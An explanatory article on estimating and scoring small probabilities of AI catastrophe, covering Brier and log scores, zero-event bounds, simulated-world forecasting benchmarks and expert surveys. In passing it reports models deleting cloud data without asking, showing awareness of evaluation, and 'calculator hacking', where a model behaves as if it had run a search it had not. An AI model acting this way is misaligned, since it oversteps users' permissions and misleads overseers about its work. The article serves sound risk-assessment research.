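# Protecting AI probability estimates about rare catastrophes from overconfidence in the tails

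## Small probabilities in AI risk assessment and how forecasts are scored

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause particular harms and how bad those harms would be. Developers and governments use the estimates to decide which models to release and what safeguards to require. The worst harms are mostly rare, so their estimated probabilities are often very small, such as one in a thousand, one in a million, or sometimes less.

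Small probabilities are easy to get wrong by large factors. Suppose a company believes that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand. With ten million conversations a day, the company expects ten bad ones and gets ten thousand. The company would find out quickly, but nobody gets such feedback about a catastrophe that happens once or never. A forecaster who gave it one chance in a million will look right every day until it happens. Overestimating a risk can also do harm, since a company may withhold a useful system or spend its safety budget in the wrong place.

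Most statistical protections against these errors pull extreme estimates toward moderate ones. This also blurs real differences between risks, so whether a protection is worth using depends on where the estimates come from and how wrong they tend to be.

### Where the small numbers come from

Some small probabilities in AI risk assessment come from asking people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting world events). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human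 workers. The median was 1% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Estimates also differ between groups. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Hadshar describes, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, while the median domain expert's estimate was 35 times as high, at 0.35%.

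Language models now supply estimates as well. A set of risk models for AI-assisted cybercrime can need thousands of estimates, and experts are hard to recruit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part. The study therefore also used estimates from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different experts. One human specialist then looked for implausible values among the model's estimates of how much AI would help attackers.

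*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four tests of such simulated experts. They check whether the model's estimates track the difficulty of hacking tasks, whether the estimated help to attackers grows with the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, whether estimates move the right way when the attacker or the defender gets stronger, and whether the trends resemble those of human experts. An estimator could pass all four and still give 0.2% when it should give 2%. Small errors also compound when a risk model multiplies its factors. Four independent steps at 5% each give about 6 in a million, but if each step should have been 10%, the correct product is 100 in a million. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that simulated experts were new and lacked empirical validation, though many strongly wanted research on whether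 they could substitute for human panels.

The remaining source is counting. Before releasing a new model, a developer can test how it would behave by having it write the next response in real conversations from an earlier model, then counting the bad responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this test for 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, a level that includes deleting cloud data without asking the user. It flagged none at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies far rarer outputs in small models, with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. At those probabilities, plain counting is impractical and some more sophisticated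 methods return an estimate of exactly zero.

### Calibration, sharpness and log-odds

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 1% of the events she gives a 1% chance should happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, require this at each forecast value separately. That matters for rare events because a forecaster can be well calibrated at 30% but poorly calibrated at 0.1%.

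A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did, but her forecast is clearly more useful. It has more sharpness, meaning that its probabilities depart from a single uniform value and so distinguish likelier candidates from less likely ones.

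Percentages make small probabilities look alike. One in a thousand and one in a million differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), show the difference more clearly. Even odds are 0 on this scale, one in a thousand is −6.9 and one in a million is −13.8. The distance from one in a thousand to one in a million is therefore about the same as the distance from even odds to one in a thousand, which better reflects how much evidence it takes to reach such a low probability.

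For yes-or-no events, the tail means probabilities near 0 or 1. A confident error is a forecast near 0 for an event that then happens, or near 1 for one that does not. Overconfidence in the tail is a property of many forecasts together. Let f be a small forecast probability, and q the frequency with which events happen when the forecaster says f. She is overconfident in the tail if q is greater than f, and overestimates rare events if q is smaller than f. For forecasts near 1, she is overconfident if events happen less often than she says.

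A single confident error does not prove overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 1% to each of 200 events should expect about two of them to happen. A record without such errors does not prove calibration either.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard rules, written as penalties so that lower is better, are:

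Brier: (f − y)²

Log: −ln f if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it does not

Some authors, including Paleka and colleagues, drop the minus sign from the log score, so that higher scores are better. The scoring rules give similar results for moderate forecasts but diverge in the tail.

| Forecast | Log-odds | Brier penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if the event happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
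| 1% | −4.6 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | ∞ |

The infinite penalty occurs in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin's. But the Korean forecasts' mean log score is infinite, compared with 0.587 for Trinity's, because a single outcome that a forecaster has declared impossible makes the whole average infinite. Some scoring rules cap the penalty to avoid this.

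Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability. If the event has probability q and she reports f, the expected penalties are:

Brier: q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at f = q.

If an event has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected log loss is −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is (f − q)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f is below q and positive when f is above q, so the minimum is again at f = q.

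In the conclave, the discerning forecaster scores better under both rules than the one who gave everybody 1%. Her average Brier penalty is 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the other forecaster, and her average log penalty is 0.032, compared with 0.056.

Even a perfect forecaster pays some penalty, because the world is uncertain. What a bad forecast costs is the excess loss, the expected penalty for f minus the expected penalty for q:

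Brier: (f − q)²

Log: q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, represents both expressions on a graph. With scores now defined so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against her belief, forms a curve that bends upward. The excess loss is the vertical gap at q between this curve and its tangent at f. (Neyman's Brier score adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.) For the Brier score, the curve is a parabola and bends equally everywhere, so the excess loss depends only on the distance between f and q. The log score's curve bends increasingly sharply toward 0 and 1, so the same distance produces a larger excess loss there.

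The error described at the beginning, a forecast of one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand, has an excess loss of about 0.000001 under the Brier score and 0.0059 under the log score. If the two numbers are swapped, the Brier loss stays the same, but the log loss falls to 0.00099, about a sixth of what it was. For a given small true probability, however, the log score penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. When the true probability is one in a million, a forecast of one in a thousand has an excess log loss of 0.00099, while a forecast of one in a billion has a loss of only about 0.000006. The Brier score barely penalizes any of these errors. Forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% adds a Brier loss of 0.01, ten thousand times as much as forecasting one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand.

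Averages over many questions have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% base rate (the frequency of the event among comparable cases). A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but does somewhat better on the coin tosses, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Neyman recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But neither score accounts for the size of the harm, and even the log score penalizes the thousandfold error less than a third as much as saying 40% when the true probability is 50%.

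### Why experience rarely corrects a tail estimate

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer the same series of questions about rare events, each with a true probability of one in a thousand. Ann says one in a million every time and Ben says one in a thousand. After 100 questions there is a 90% chance that no event has happened, which would put Ann ahead under both scoring rules, because the lower number earns the smaller penalty on every uneventful question. After 1,000 questions she still has a 37% chance of being ahead. When an event does happen, she loses as much ground to Ben under the log score as she gains over about 6,900 uneventful questions. Ben wins in the long run, but until the first event, whoever gave the lowest number has the best score, and a forecaster who said zero would have a perfect one.

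How much does a clean record prove? If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%; with any larger p, so clean a record would have been a surprise. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

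If an event never occurs in a thousand trials, the strongest claim the trials support is that its probability is below 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of "below one in a million" takes about three million trials without the event, and more if it occurs even once.

OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks without a severity-4 flag therefore imply a rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000. The true rate could be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million. The bound also assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 1 in 9,000. The bound covers only the conditions of the test. OpenAI warns that the results apply more to internal use than to public use, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the runs.

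Differences between testing and real use can affect a forecast's accuracy more than sample size does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployment to forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Most forecasts were fairly close. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which more samples would not have fixed.

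Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. For that, 3/n is too low a threshold, because an auditor may overlook something that appears only once. They assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection threshold of roughly 1 in 35,000, or 20/n. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million; the chance that it would is about 10%.

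Researchers can get around the shortage when they can run a model at will. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, produces three chosen words in a given order. For a sequence with a probability of 1.25 in a million, plain sampling needs 2.4 million outputs to land within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. (This is 3/p, the same rule solved for the number of samples, since an estimate based on no hits is useless.) The paper's method needs only 1,152 outputs but requires extra training. Such methods are needed because models are used so widely that events testers have almost no chance of seeing will still occur after public release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

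There is too little experience to test real-world estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, supporting the panel's figure of 0.08% would take 3,750 comparable periods without a catastrophe, and there is only one. Experience cannot settle even the 35-fold disagreement of 2022, because if the domain experts were right, a catastrophe would occur about once in 286 such periods. Ordinary forecasting questions about rare events are more common, but there are still too few to show how well language models handle them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) therefore asks models about simulated worlds, where the simulator can provide a good estimate of the true probability even when the event is rare.

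## Whether forecasts of rare events run too low or too high

Raising very small probabilities helps only if they were too small. If a model already gives 10% to events that happen 1% of the time, raising its estimates makes them less accurate.

In recent tests, language models err in both directions. Their average forecasts on yes-or-no questions about rare events are too high, partly because of how researchers choose the questions. On questions about how large a quantity will become, their upper estimates are usually too low. Nobody knows which way human estimates of catastrophes err, and changing the question's format can shift them by a factor of several hundred thousand.

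### Rare events in simulated worlds

The most detailed evidence comes from *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in November 2026. Its researchers pause a simulated world and generate a text report on its condition. A language model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers also run the world forward 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers, and treat the share of runs in which an event occurs as its true probability, q. Because the worlds are new, their outcomes cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Such leaks are one of the two main problems Paleka and colleagues see in tests of language-model forecasters.

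The test uses 1,000 replays and counts an event as rare if it occurs in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. The probabilities therefore run from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and the results may not carry over to estimates of 1 in a million.

One of the worlds is Micropolis, an open-source version of the 1989 computer game SimCity. The researchers let 15 cities develop without a player and paused each at two dates. At each pause, they asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, ranging from three to ten game years. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 were about rare events. Twenty-four models answered them, mostly at their lowest reasoning setting.

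Every model overestimated the probability of the rare events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model scored better than a forecaster who always answers 5%. The test scores these questions by excess log loss in bits. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, a forecast of 5% has an excess loss of 0.025 bits, and a forecast of 30% has an excess loss of 0.42 bits.

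More capable models overshot less. The rank correlation between a model's average forecast and its general capability, as measured by an index of many AI benchmarks, was −0.68. The researchers also tested the models' knowledge of the game with 206 statements about how Micropolis works. After allowing for general capability, models that did better on this test also forecast moderately likely events better (a correlation of 0.59), but they had almost no advantage on rare events (0.12).

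The results were similar in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each to turn 210. On 300 questions about rare events, the true probabilities averaged 2%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Every model again scored worse than a constant forecast of 5%. The models did best on questions about civil wars, with an average loss of 0.057 bits, and worst on questions about which form of government a civilization would have, with an average loss of 0.624 bits.

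In this game the models also did badly on events that were not rare. Where the true probability was about 9%, their forecasts averaged 26%, and where it was about 91%, they averaged only 38%. The models overestimated unlikely events and underestimated likely ones, so the problem seems to be that they could tell little from the reports, and not that rare events in particular confused them. (Some forecasting systems correct for hedged answers by extremizing, which pushes probabilities away from 50%.)

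### How the way of asking changes the forecasts

The number of questions in a prompt also affects the forecasts. In one experiment, eight models answered questions about five of the Micropolis cities, with between one and 100 questions per prompt. With one question per prompt, the average forecast for a rare event was 15.1 percentage points too high. This error fell to 9.6 points with four questions and 7.2 points with 50, the number used in the main test. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, so adding questions lowered the forecasts but hardly improved the models' ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones.

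Part of the cause was that GPT-5 Mini copied a sample number from the prompt. The prompt illustrated the answer format with 0.65 and 0.03, and the model answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the single-question prompts. With two questions per prompt, it did so only 1.9% of the time. Copying doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing every answer of 0.65 reduced the average loss on single-question prompts from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, still more than twice the loss of 0.100 bits with 50 questions per prompt.

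In FreeCiv, grouping the questions also improved the scores on rare events, but it worsened them on nearly certain events and on those in between. On 231 in-between questions, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, while the true average was 49%. The comparison is rough because the two runs took place on different dates and differed in other ways. Still, grouping seems to lower a model's answers generally, which helps only when the right answer is low. Asking a model about one risk at a time may therefore produce higher numbers than sending it a long list.

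### Why selecting rare events exaggerates the overestimate

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can appear to overestimate rare events. Suppose that half of 1,000 events have a true probability of 1% and half have 9%, and the forecaster has no way to tell them apart. Her best forecast is 5% for every event, and about 5% of them will happen. But if a researcher later groups the events by true probability, she will seem to have overestimated the 1% events fivefold and underestimated the 9% events.

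*ForecastBench-Sim* selects its rare events by their true probability. The models see a short report, while the replays start from the complete state of the game, so even the best possible forecaster would miss some of the differences between events. The researchers acknowledge the problem with an example. Suppose the reports contain no information and the average event has a 20% chance, so the best forecast is 20%. If the researchers pick questions so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected excess Brier loss of that forecast is 1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.173, which is worse than the loss of 0.083 from always forecasting 50%.

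Noise has a similar effect. Suppose events have a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster's odds are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, so her log-odds are right on average. Her forecasts are then about 9.2% and 0.1%, which average 4.6%. She appears to overestimate rare events almost fivefold, but half of her forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, and the average hides these errors, which do the most harm.

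Comparing the models with a base-rate forecaster helps show how much of the overestimate is due to selection. The base-rate forecaster, which the researchers also scored, answers each question with the average probability of the same event in the other worlds, and it does not adjust for selection either. In Micropolis, 16 of the 24 models beat it on rare events, so selection could account for much of the overestimate there. In FreeCiv, only nine did. The effect of prompt length is harder to explain by selection, because the questions were the same and the forecasts tracked the truth about equally well.

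Whether the models' low forecasts were overconfident is a separate question, because it starts from the forecast and not from the true probability. On the 750 FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models made 3,189 forecasts below 10%. These averaged 4.9%, but the events had an average true probability of 43.6%. The models also made 7,200 forecasts about the rare events, whose true probabilities averaged 2%. Even if all 7,200 had been below 10%, the events with forecasts below 10% would still have happened about 15% of the time:

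(3,189 × 0.436 + 7,200 × 0.02) / 10,389 ≈ 0.15

On these questions, the models that overestimated rare events were also overconfident when they gave low probabilities. But the 15% figure depends on the mix of questions. The researchers chose two and a half times as many moderately likely events as rare ones and left out events that never occurred in the replays. If most questions had been about very rare events, the figure would have been lower and the overconfidence might have disappeared. A model's low forecasts are therefore less reliable when many of the risks it assesses are quite likely.

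### The forecaster's dilemma

Public debate usually looks at forecasts only after something extreme has happened. After a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to show that judging forecasts only after catastrophes is a mistake, because the best strategy is then always to predict one.

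They demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Both parts average zero, and their variances are 1/3 and 2/3. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5 before reporting it. Over 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35.

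This happens because very high outcomes are mostly luck, so nobody could have known in advance which cases would have them. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so the ideal forecaster is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecasts average 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which the staff ask whether the forecast was good. If they ask only on such days, even a calibrated forecast will seem too low. The same happens with yes-or-no events. If 1,000 events each have a 1% chance, about ten will happen. On those ten, a forecaster who always says 50% will score better than one who always says 1%, but will score worse on the other 990. An inquiry after an AI accident would make the same mistake if it trusted whoever had given the highest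 estimate.

*ForecastBench-Sim* avoids this problem by choosing its rare events before looking at any particular outcome. But it chooses them by their true probability, which rewards low forecasts, just as choosing events that happened rewards high ones. In FreeCiv, the nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were those with the lowest forecasts overall. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events but 22nd on moderately likely ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd.

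Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A calibrated forecaster still looks calibrated after this selection, but it requires a record of every forecast, including the many that nobody had reason to revisit.

### Quantities that outgrow the forecast

For many risks, forecasters need to estimate how bad an event will be as well as whether it will happen. *ForecastBench-Sim* therefore also asked for percentiles of quantities such as a civilization's population. The outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, so someone who prepared only for those levels would have been underprepared more than half the time.

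The researchers found a larger error in forecasts of measles cases in the United States, using data from 1928 to 1962. Twenty-eight models received the first weeks of a season as unlabelled numbers and forecast the following weeks. Twenty weeks ahead, cases exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. Every model's rate was above the 25% expected of well-calibrated forecasts, and even two weeks ahead the average was 60.4%.

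Part of the measles error comes from another selection effect. The researchers chose seasons with sufficiently large outbreaks and used data from the whole season to start each forecast before the peak. A forecaster who saw only the early numbers could not know that a large outbreak would follow, so even an ideal forecaster's 75th percentile might have been too low. Telling the models what the numbers represented did not help. On a smaller set of matched series, the rate was 85.5% without this information and 91.8% with it.

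This problem affects the FreeCiv result less, since the researchers compared each forecast with all 1,000 replays. But the result comes from only eight games, in which most quantities grow strongly after turn 60. It also varies by question. For the number of wonders (large monuments) built in the whole world, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile only 8.2% of the time. The 75th percentile is also not far into the tail, whereas formal tests of tail calibration use outcomes beyond a very high threshold.

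The same models overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate large quantities. Both errors would follow if their answers stay too close to what seems unremarkable, which is a middling probability for an event and modest growth for a quantity. In that case, lowering all the numbers would improve the forecasts of rare events but worsen those of quantities.

### Whether stronger models overshoot

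*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier study by three of the same four researchers, seems to find the opposite. It tested models on series that grow faster and faster and then may suddenly turn. More capable models forecast these series worse because they set their upper percentiles too high when the series turned.

In one experiment, the models saw 60 days of rising case numbers from a simulated epidemic and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A public-health intervention later slowed the spread, and cases fell. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was +0.61. So the problem arises when accelerating growth ends, not in every crash.

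Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash and episodes of hyperinflation. In its forecasts of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. The models had the relevant knowledge, since they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when the researchers asked them directly about the hyperinflation episodes.

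Yet even these models' upper percentiles were too low on average. Ninety percent of outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile, but only 61% did in FreeCiv at the longest horizon, and only 21% did for measles 16 weeks ahead. The more capable models set higher 90th percentiles and so came closer to 90%. The two studies therefore mostly agree on the average direction of the error.

The two studies appear to conflict because one counts how often outcomes exceed the forecast and the other measures how far off the forecasts are. A standard score for a 90th percentile gives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. Suppose five measles seasons end with 1,500 cases and five with 500. Alice gives 1,000 as her 90th percentile every time. Half the outcomes exceed it, five times as many as should, and her total penalty is 2,500.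 Bob gives 1,600 in nine of the seasons, but in one that ends with 500 cases he extrapolates the early growth and gives 100,000. No outcome exceeds his percentiles, but his total penalty is 10,440, nearly all of it from the one overshoot.

Yes-or-no questions can miss such overshoots. If the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, it makes no difference whether Bob's upper estimate is 1,600 or 100,000. When Merrill and colleagues turned the models' percentiles for FreeCiv into probabilities of exceeding a single threshold, the more capable models did better (correlation of +0.50), but they did worse when scored on the full range of the same forecasts (−0.51).

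The choice of series also matters. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had ended. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, since it penalizes forecasters who took continued growth seriously and leaves out the cases in which they would have been right. The measles seasons were not chosen for a sudden turn, and the pattern was weaker there, with a correlation of −0.41 at 20 weeks. In a comparable set of models, the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 when the models were told in one sentence that the numbers described a communicable disease.

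One disagreement remains, about FreeCiv quantities. *ForecastBench-Sim* finds that more capable models do better at every horizon, while Merrill and colleagues find that they do worse at the longest one. The most likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Merrill and colleagues, in the earlier study, asked about each civilization's treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation between capability and performance on quantities that often decline weakened to −0.26, which could be due to chance. *ForecastBench-Sim* did not ask for forecasts of the treasury's size, and 240 of its 300 questions about quantities concern running totals, such as technologies discovered or cities captured. These can grow quickly but do not crash. The two studies also used different models, and neither tested this explanation directly.

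For a risk that may grow explosively, lowering a strong model's upper estimates would prevent some enormous overshoots. But those estimates are already too low most of the time, and lowering them would leave even more outcomes above them.

### A model's forecasts of its own success

Models can also greatly overestimate their chance of succeeding at something unlikely. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, choosing only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, most of which had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's average probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about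 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model chose the problems using its own forecasts, which would not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, so the selection does not explain the error. The forecasts were still informative. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine successes.

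Moving these forecasts toward 50% would have removed only part of the error. The model's Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have improved it to 0.25, and forecasting 10.3% for every problem would have improved it to 0.093. The forecasts needed to fall well below 50%, and only a record of past results could have shown that.

The experiment includes no forecasts below 50%, so it can't show how the model treats probabilities near zero. Some of the solved problems also shared a method, so the nine successes are fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. Still, by overestimating success, the model underestimated failure, giving it an average probability of 38% when it happened 90% of the time. A model that was equally optimistic about a safeguard it had designed would badly underestimate the chance of an accident.

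### Human estimates and the format of the question

The best-known human estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 35-fold disagreement about AI catastrophe by 2030. The 169 participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%.

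It is hard to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many members of that movement work on extinction risks, so the experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. Participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but that is a different skill from predicting catastrophes.

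By mid-2025 the answers to 38 shorter-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters did so more, and that language models scored significantly higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Like the models in FreeCiv, the forecasters underestimated a fast-growing quantity. They may also have underestimated the danger from AI, but faster progress does not translate directly into a probability of extinction.

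More discussion did not settle the matter either. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and the groups remained far apart after 50 to 100 hours of work. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said the best short-term question the participants could find would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap. He also said of the tournament's estimates that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

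Question format changed the public's answers by far more than that 250-fold disagreement. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

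The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it cannot show which had the larger effect. Percentages may lead people to think in whole numbers, which makes 1% feel like the lowest reasonable answer. A list that includes very unlikely events may lead them to think the answer should be tiny. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to these influences, since many had thought about the risks before or were used to working with probabilities. But the survey did not test them, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still change their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

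No single correction can suit both sets of answers. For example, replacing every estimate below 1% with 1% would leave the first set's medians unchanged and multiply the second set's medians by 150,000 and 300,000.

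## The chance that the estimate itself is mistaken

The survey answers about extinction were judgements, but other small probabilities come from an explicit argument, such as a physical calculation or a set of safety tests, and that argument can be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they made a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake may then matter much more than the calculated risk.

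Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. The physicists calculated only P(X|A). In the paper's example, P(X|A) is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

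The formula follows from the axioms of probability, but concluding from it that a calculated risk is far too low requires three premises. The calculation must assume its own soundness, arguments of its kind must fail at a rate much higher than the probability it gives, and the risk must be substantial if the argument is flawed. The first premise is hard to deny, because any allowance for error is part of an argument that could also be flawed. There is also good evidence that arguments often fail. Most of the disagreement is about how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed.

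A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. If half of the possible flaws in the example meant no risk at all, the total would still be about one in two million, 500 times the calculated figure. The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. As Ord and colleagues point out, adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a probability of 0.001% but only moves 10% to 10.001%. For probabilities near 1, doubt about the argument lowers the estimate instead.

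### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues note that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher still, because journals don't retract every flawed paper.

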